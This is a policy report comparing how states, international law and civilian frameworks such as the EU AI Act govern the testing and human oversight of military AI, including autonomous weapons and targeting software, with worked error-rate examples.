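Different kinds of Chinese texts are evidence of different things. An official statement on military AI shows which commitments Beijing wants other governments to hear. A published standard can show how engineers are supposed to test a system, but not whether the army follows it. An article by a Chinese officer saying that commanders cannot yet trust AI shows that officer's opinion and perhaps what the army lets its officers discuss. Outsiders would need a particular system's test records to verify that it is reliable.

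Little of this is confirmed for China. The Chinese experts who helped agree on the CNAS test practices did not represent their government. Gowri describes China's rules on generative AI as restrictive, but notes that they do not directly cover military AI.

South Korea leads an international initiative on responsible military AI with the Netherlands. This is evidence of diplomatic interest, but it does not establish what Korean developers must test. The requirements in South Korea, Australia and Russia are unconfirmed.

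The best evidence of an Israeli rule is the army's statement about its targeting directives, quoted earlier in connection with Lavender. Those directives govern analysts' work, and in the statement the army doesn't disclose what error rate it accepts from its software or who measures it.

In the table, "unknown" means that an entry is unconfirmed, not that the state has no such rule.

| State | Document and date | Binding or advisory | Test requirements | Human oversight rule | Who checks |
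|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | ETAI framework and guidelines, October 2024 | No law or penalty behind it | Criteria exist, but the public description gives no tests or pass marks | Unknown | DRDO has a key role; the evaluators are unknown |
| Japan | Research and development guideline, June 2025; Defence AI Vision, November 2026 | Ministry policy; the guideline has no legal force | Several performance measures, realistic data and security checks, without pass marks | No lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement | The defence ministry, with outside advice on technical matters |
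| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Israel | Army targeting directives, date unknown | Binding on analysts, by the army's account | Unknown | Analysts must examine each target independently | Unknown |
| Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

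## What do international law and international commitments add?

International law requires most states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. For a weapon that relies on AI, this check depends on test results, but no treaty sets an acceptable error rate. States have also made voluntary commitments to test military AI rigorously. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an agreement on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

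### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not. The Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

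A reviewer has to ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces could use it lawfully in the conditions they plan for. For an artillery shell, the answer to the last question depends on how far it usually lands from the aim point. For a drone that picks its own targets, the answer depends on the drone's error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them.

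Suppose such a drone passes 500 civilian vehicles on each mission over a town. Under the zero-failure rule, testing it on 299 civilian vehicles without a false alarm shows, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean an average of almost five wrong attacks per mission. Testing it on 2,995 vehicles without a false alarm lowers the limit to 0.1%, but a drone with that rate would still have a 39% chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle on each mission.

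The same drone would have a 0.5% chance of doing so over a stretch of desert with five civilian vehicles. The words "some or all circumstances" matter because a reviewer could reasonably approve the drone for the desert and refuse it for the town. To distinguish the two cases, the reviewer would need the error rate and an estimate of civilian traffic.

### From the rule of distinction to a test

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Testers can answer many of the questions this raises about the drone:

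- How often does it mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, counted separately for buses, tractors and ambulances?
- How much does that rate rise at dusk, in rain or with a different camera?
- How often does it fail to recognise soldiers who are surrendering?
- What does it do when it cannot classify an object?
- If an operator cancels an attack, how quickly does it break off?

Testers cannot answer other questions from a picture alone. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but whether a driver is doing so depends on what is in the van and where it is going. A house that was a command post yesterday may be only a home today. Testers can include such cases if intelligence officers supply the right answers, but the drone will then need the same intelligence in battle.

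The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Testers could compare a system's judgments with those of experienced officers, but this would measure agreement rather than lawfulness. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office questioned before the November conference whether machines can make such complex assessments. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to judge whether a measured rate is low enough.

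The protocol doesn't define "new" either. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that this makes it unclear when constantly changing software needs a review. A lawyer cannot reread the file after every update, and a fixed timetable would miss a bad update between reviews. The army could instead agree in advance on what would reopen a review. For example, the lawyer would reopen it if regression tests found that a retrained detector flagged more civilian vehicles than the approved version in any tested condition.

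### Does targeting software need a legal review?

Article 36 also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", and Goussac and Boulanin conclude that some military AI may fall outside the article. Decision support software is the hardest to classify.

The argument against legally reviewing software that only recommends targets as a weapon is that it injures nobody. A person decides on each attack, and the law already applies to that decision. Armies have long used maps, binoculars and card indexes to find targets, and nobody expects lawyers to review those as weapons. A broad reading could also overwhelm a small legal staff with reviews of planning tools and databases.

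On the other side, the protocol covers means and methods as well as weapons, so its drafters evidently meant it to reach beyond munitions. A headquarters that starts choosing most of its targets from a computer's list has changed how it fights. The software's errors can also survive human review. In the earlier example, hurried reviewers left 297 civilian objects on a list with only 90 military ones. A lawyer who examined each strike separately would see one plausible file at a time and might never learn the system's error rate.

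The second argument is stronger for software whose output regularly leads to attacks, and weak for a program that schedules fuel deliveries. States can require a review of targeting software as a matter of policy without first settling what the treaty means. If the law turns out not to require it, the review will have taken up some of their lawyers' time.

### Declarations on responsible use

Governments have also made broader promises outside the law of war. The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea led the Blueprint for Action, which came out of the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Blueprint followed a Call to Action. A summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a declaration on human control of weapons that use AI.

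Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles from 2019 to 2025, including these three, NATO's and several national ones. Commitments to reliability, safety and security are prominent in them. In practice, these commitments mean rigorous testing throughout a system's life, safeguards that detect malfunctions, and a way to disengage the system. If a system keeps learning in service, its users should monitor it to check that its critical safety features still work.

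These commitments are broader than Article 36 because they apply to military AI in general, not only to weapons. They are also less precise, since "rigorous" testing could mean almost any number of trials.

A 2025 resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, provided for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show governments' positions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

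### What the experts agreed in September

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

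GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, suggests what such an agreement might require. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should test these weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operational environments, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They should also take steps against biased data and automation bias. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued during the talks for realistic simulations because tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

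The draft also suggests limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Limiting the number of attacks is useful even if tests got the drone's error rate wrong, because a drone that may attack only once can destroy at most one wrong vehicle before somebody checks the result.

Negotiators spent much of their effort deciding which weapons the text covers. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that they had settled on a test based on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by calling a weapon's autonomous mode a secondary feature. But the December draft covers only systems that engage targets without an operator's intervention, so software that recommends targets to a person would not be covered.

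He also addressed the question, left open by the American directive, of who selects the targets when an officer orders a drone to attack "the tanks in this valley". Officers have chosen the targets if they have identified a particular formation, but if they have only named a class of target and the drone decides which objects belong to it, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice, for example if an officer saw six tanks in the valley an hour ago and the drone finds nine.

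The final report is weaker than some states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That understanding is hard to achieve without testing.

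In the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews. By the last day of the talks the word was "must", but Turkey stated for the record that this reflected only each state's existing obligations. A state outside Additional Protocol I could therefore accept the sentence without accepting a new duty.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, reports that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from that text as it then stood. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) considered the August draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

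Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of the three could block a decision. Russia had argued in September that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control them.

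Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down", CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

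Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce an instrument, which was not part of their earlier mandate. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and until then nobody has to change how they test weapons.

### Do the commitments reach procurement?

A commitment to test military AI matters little unless it affects what an army buys. Goussac and Boulanin examined whether such commitments do so in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, using public documents, interviews and a closed workshop.

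| State | How it buys faster | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Units order directly from an online market with over 1,000 products | How the legal and ethical review of those products works |
| United States | The Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months | How officials apply the rules on testing and ethics in that time |
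| Britain | A 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment and three for digital programmes | How the commitment to responsible AI affects purchases |

Britain has begun to build a shared way of checking suppliers' claims. In November 2025 it started a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Ukraine has the most urgent reason to buy quickly, and its digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose rules for defence AI.

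Goussac and Boulanin find it difficult to establish how these states carry out their commitments. The states may be doing so in ways outsiders can't see, since the relevant contracts and test reports may be secret. The study covers three countries chosen because they have tried to speed up procurement, so it can't show what the typical signatory does. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries helped fund it, and the Dutch government is one of REAIM's leaders.

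The study recommends that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test procedures. Contracts could also require suppliers to hand over what lawyers need for each review. A supplier that knows from the start that it must show a false-alarm rate below 0.1% can collect the footage it needs while it builds the detector.

### Promises that nobody can inspect

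Critics of voluntary commitments object that nobody can verify them. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may carry different software, and an update can change that software the day after an inspection. Test records would be better evidence, but an enemy could learn from them when the weapon fails. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

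A binding treaty would not remove this difficulty. Article 36 is binding, but it does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely know how thorough the reviews were. A treaty would make it easier to accuse a state of breaking the law, but the accuser would still need evidence.

Supporters reply that the declarations establish shared practice even without inspections. Allies who ask for the same documents make testing cheaper for suppliers, and an officer who wants more trials can cite the government's promise. Their argument seems most plausible where an army benefits from keeping the promise. Every army wants its drones to avoid hitting its own trucks, and will probably test for that whether or not anyone checks. An unverifiable promise is weakest where the army is harmed less by a mistake, such as when a drone mistakes a bus in enemy territory for a troop carrier.

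So far, the nine sets of principles show more clearly that states use the same terms than that they follow the same practices. Governments could publish their requirements for suppliers without revealing test results. Outsiders could then see whether a government had set a limit on false alarms for civilian vehicles, how many trials it required, and under what conditions. They could also ask why an ally's limit was, for example, ten times stricter.

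## How do defence frameworks differ from civilian ones?

Civilian rules give people more ways to challenge an AI system that harms them, while defence rules set stricter tests for weapons, including how they perform against an enemy. The European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk civilian systems to December 2027 and August 2028. No general AI framework, civilian or defence, sets a maximum failure rate for systems such as object detectors.

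### Where the AI Act stops

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. Article 2(3) excludes systems that companies sell or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of which organisation is involved. A private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army is exempt, but the Act covers soldiers who use the same software to help police find a missing child.

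The Council of the EU's published text of the AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is only partly convincing. International law restricts whom an army may attack, but it has nothing like the Act's detailed duties on training data, automatic records and instructions for users.

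*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it. The article also says that national security, which the Act does not cover, is hard to separate from public security, which it does. For example, if a government monitors a forest border because foreign saboteurs have crossed it, and the border police also use the images to catch smugglers, the purpose is no longer exclusively national security. The government might still claim that it is, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise without seeing secret files.

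### When one product has two kinds of user

The Act's preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties by itself, covers products with both military and civilian uses. A company that sells a detector for both uses must make it comply with the Act, although the army's use of it stays exempt. An army that buys a detector made for the police is also exempt, whether or not it modifies the product. If the police use a detector made for the army, even temporarily, they must ensure that it complies.

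Borrowing a detector from the army is awkward for the police because they would need records of its training data, which the army may have classified. Under British rules, a model's classification must be at least as high as that of its training data. An EU army with a similar rule might be able to lend the police the detector but not the records, and a police force that needed the detector for a week could hardly recreate them.

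### What the Act asks of high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI with which border authorities detect, recognise or identify people. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has these main duties:

- **Risk management:** identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance.
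- **Data:** use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and that suit the place and setting of use.
- **Human oversight:** design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
- **Accuracy:** state the system's accuracy in its instructions, along with known conditions that could change it.
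- **Robustness:** make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup.
- **Cybersecurity:** protect it against manipulation by outsiders, including poisoned training data.

Fixing thresholds in advance stops a provider from measuring first and then declaring the result good enough, but the provider still chooses the thresholds. A provider that promised a false-alarm rate below 10% would need only about a tenth as many trials to demonstrate it as one that promised a rate below 1%. The Act requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could object to the laxer threshold, but the law sets no number for the authority to cite.

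Technical standards were supposed to give providers more detail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states in its preamble that these standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and checking systems. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Police forces with older systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives high-risk systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 if they are already in service when the duties begin.

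The same amendment weakened a duty that matters for human oversight. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, so a police force could comply by offering a course even if its staff retained none of it.

For most listed uses, including border control, providers check their own compliance before selling a system, and national authorities can investigate later. White & Case's *Long awaited EU AI Act becomes law* gives the maximum fine for banned practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

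### Civilian rules in America and India

NIST, the American standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An agency applying it to a border detector would name the people responsible, describe the use and whom it could harm, test the detector, and then decide what to do about the risks, possibly by not using it. The framework sets no minimum level of performance, so an organisation can follow every step and still accept a poor detector.

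US civilian agencies also have binding rules. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also seek feedback from users and the public, and offer people affected by its decisions a human review or an appeal where appropriate. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or grant a waiver.

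M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, though NSPM-11 calls for the policy for those systems to resemble it where appropriate. Testing and monitoring should carry over easily, but appeals are harder to transfer because a person on a target list can't know there is anything to appeal.

NSPM-11 states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Such clauses are routine in presidential directives, so this one reveals less about the administration's attitude to AI than the choice of whom to protect. The accountability section covers free speech, civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. The directive mentions foreign civilians only in its statement of purpose, as people whom precise operations can spare. The civil liberties group EPIC calls even the promises about constitutional rights "lip service".

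India's civilian guidelines are weaker than the EU's law. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists seven principles, including accountability, fairness and safety. The drafting committee would rely mainly on voluntary measures and existing laws, such as the one on personal data. The summary says that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is unclear who is liable when AI causes harm, and that users often have no effective way to complain. The committee wants a national database of AI incidents and compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors.

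The five published principles of ETAI, India's defence framework, omit accountability. They also omit the aim, set out in India's civilian guidelines, that people keep meaningful control of AI "wherever possible". But the civilian guidelines include the principle of "innovation over restraint", which is consistent with the Pentagon's AI strategy, so they are not more cautious in every respect.

India's defence and civilian frameworks could share technical standards. Gowri notes that the defence standards directorate already adopts civilian Indian Standards so that products can serve both markets. A common standard for measuring a detector's error rate would spare companies from testing the same thing twice, though the army would still need to set its own maximum acceptable rate.

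### Civil aviation

Aviation is a more demanding civilian model than any of these. Engineers must show the regulator that a failure which would destroy a large passenger aircraft is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. They could not show this by flying, because the zero-failure rule would require about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight.

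Engineers combine tests with evidence about how they designed the aircraft and its software, including records that trace each part of a program to a written requirement. This method doesn't suit learned models well because training examples partly replace the written requirements. A joint group (G-34/WG-114) of the standards bodies SAE, in America, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation, though its publication is unconfirmed. The group's work could also influence military aircraft. The European Defence Agency treats military systems that must meet both civilian and defence rules as a separate problem. A drone that crosses civilian airspace on its way to a training range could be one such system.

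### The frameworks side by side

The table compares the EU and US civilian rules with three defence frameworks. "Unknown" means that an entry is unconfirmed.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | US civilian agencies | US defence | British defence | Indian defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A common market for AI that is safe and respects rights | Faster adoption with public trust | Faster adoption and military advantage | Military advantage from dependable AI | Trustworthy AI for defence |
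| Who is protected | People in the EU whom a system affects | People whose rights or safety a decision affects | Troops, Americans' civil liberties, and civilians under the law of war | Everyone a system affects, including the targets of attacks | Unknown |
| Threat assumed | Faults, misuse and outsiders who manipulate the system | Mainly errors and unfair results | An enemy who adapts | An enemy who adapts | Security is a principle; the details are unpublished |
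| Test evidence | Results against thresholds the provider fixed in advance | Tests before use and monitoring afterwards | Realistic trials for autonomous weapons; looser rules for other AI | Tests across the operating envelope and beyond it | Unpublished criteria |
| Human oversight | People can override and stop the system | Trained staff can intervene | "Appropriate" human judgment over the use of force | Meaningful human control, through "context-appropriate" involvement | Unknown |
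| Independent checking | Authorities can investigate; most providers check themselves before sale | Reviewers inside the agency | Test offices inside the Pentagon, one of which also reports to Congress | A separate verification team and officials inside the ministry | DRDO has a key role; the evaluators are unknown |
| Transparency | Instructions for users and an EU register, partly closed | A public list of uses | Public rules, few public results | Public rules and a summary of how organisations apply them | Five principles |
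| Remedies for those harmed | A complaint to a national authority | A human review or appeal where appropriate | None from NSPM-11 | None from an internal directive | Unknown |
| Penalties | Fines | The agency must stop using the system | Officials can end contracts | A unit must stop using a system that exceeds its limits | None in law |

The differences in the aim and protection rows explain many of the others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 describes a framework for putting the most advanced and reliable AI into the hands of "America's warfighters". A framework written for the user naturally prioritises whether the system works. The AI Act must also protect people who never chose to use the system, such as a driver whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

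### One detector at a border and at the front

Suppose a company in an EU country extends the drone-mounted detector so that it finds people as well as vehicles. It sells the product to the border police, who want to stop smugglers, and to the army, which wants to find targets. From December 2027 these duties would apply:

| Duty | Border police | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Test against thresholds fixed in advance | Yes | If national rules or the contract require it |
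| Use data that suit the area | Yes | If national rules or the contract require it |
| Record events automatically | Yes | If national rules or the contract require it |
| Enable a person to override or stop the detector | Yes | If national rules require it |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | Yes | No |
| Enter the system in the EU register | Yes, in a part closed to the public | No |
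| Review its lawfulness as a weapon | No | If it counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare |
| Spare civilians and avoid excessive harm to them | No, because other laws govern police force | Yes, under the law of war |

Since the company sells one product for both purposes, the army would in practice receive a detector that meets the AI Act, but the Act would not require the army to follow the instructions for use.

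Small changes to the product could alter the police column. If the detector found only vehicles, it might fall outside the Act's list of high-risk border uses, in which case most of the duties would no longer apply. If it recognised faces, a stricter rule would require two trained people to confirm each match separately before anyone acted on it. A government may drop the second check in policing and border control if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

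The army column depends on the country. The British directive would add most of the missing duties, whether the detector steered a missile or only added trucks to a list. American rules would be stricter if the detector chose a drone's targets than if it only added trucks to a list.

The same error rate also has different consequences depending on who is flagged. If 500 innocent drivers pass the border each night and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the police will stop about five a night, or 1,825 a year. Most will lose half an hour. An asylum seeker could lose much more, especially if authorities link detectors to other software. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, warns that AI could be used to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, though it knew of no authority doing this.

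The police learn from each stop whether the detector was right. In a month they would see 15,000 innocent drivers, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, if most of them were different people. They would learn much less about the smugglers the detector missed. An army gets little such feedback from its strikes, so it has to measure the false-alarm rate beforehand.

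A system's good record at the border would be weak evidence that it will work for the army. UK Ministry of Defence rules require teams that buy a civilian robotic or autonomous system to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those of military use, and then to test how far its performance drops. The drop can be large, as it was in the Dutch experiment with camouflaged vehicles. Border police may need a smaller version of the same test, because smugglers also hide.

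### Does the lack of outside enforcement make defence rules weaker?

The difference between defence and civilian frameworks matters for people outside the armed forces. A driver whom the police wrongly stop will be able to complain to an authority with the power to investigate the detector they used. NSPM-11, JSP 936 and ETAI's published principles give no comparable right to the family of a driver whom an army wrongly kills. The family may have other routes, such as a court or a UN inquiry, but would need evidence about the software that only the army and its supplier hold.

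The claim is less convincing as a general comparison, because many civilian rules are voluntary or not yet enforceable. NIST's framework and most of India's guidelines are voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for breaking the AI Act's testing duties until December 2027. Today, a team buying a detector for the British Army must do more testing than the Act requires of a company selling one to border police in the EU.

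Armed forces can also enforce rules quickly on their own staff. A British unit has to stop using a system that behaves outside its limits, without waiting for a regulator to build a case. But internal rules aren't protected from the people in charge. Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office by half with a memo. By contrast, the EU needed a new law to postpone the AI Act's duties, passed by its Parliament and member states' governments, with published reasons. This process let opponents argue against the delay beforehand, though it didn't prevent it.

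### Do weapons safety and field trials make defence rules stricter?

Defence rules for autonomous weapons require more realistic testing than civilian rules do for high-risk AI, at least on paper. The Pentagon requires trials under realistic conditions against an enemy who uses countermeasures. The EU's AI Act allows but does not require high-risk systems to be tested in real-world conditions, so a company could test a border detector entirely on stored pictures if they were representative enough.

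Realistic trials are usually few, however. An army that flew 30 independent passes over hidden vehicles without a miss could claim, with 95% confidence, only that its detector misses fewer than about 10%. A company that recorded 2,995 different civilian cars at a border crossing without a false alarm could claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The two trials measure different kinds of error, and only the army's includes an enemy. An army that skipped the cheaper test on civilian vehicles because it had already run the field trial would know very little about how often its detector mistakes a bus for a military truck.

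Weapons safety practice also helps less with targeting than its reputation suggests. Engineers have traditionally used it to keep weapons from exploding in storage, harming their crews or flying off course. By that standard, a missile that flies exactly where the detector sent it has worked properly, even if it hits a school bus. Britain goes further and requires the safety case to cover hazards from the AI.

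For decision support software, civilian rules on human oversight can be more specific than American military ones. The AI Act identifies automation bias as a particular concern in systems that give recommendations, and it requires providers to design them so that users can guard against it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover such software. Software that flags people at a border could therefore be subject to more specific oversight requirements than software that adds people to a target list.

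An army can adopt civilian requirements without waiting for a law. The Ministry of Defence already tells its teams to adopt civilian standards where possible and to consult military ones for the rest. A company that sells to both the police and the army will have to write the technical file for the police anyway, so the army could require a copy in its contract and use its limited trials to test the system against netting, decoys and jamming. The army would have to check that the file describes the version it is buying.
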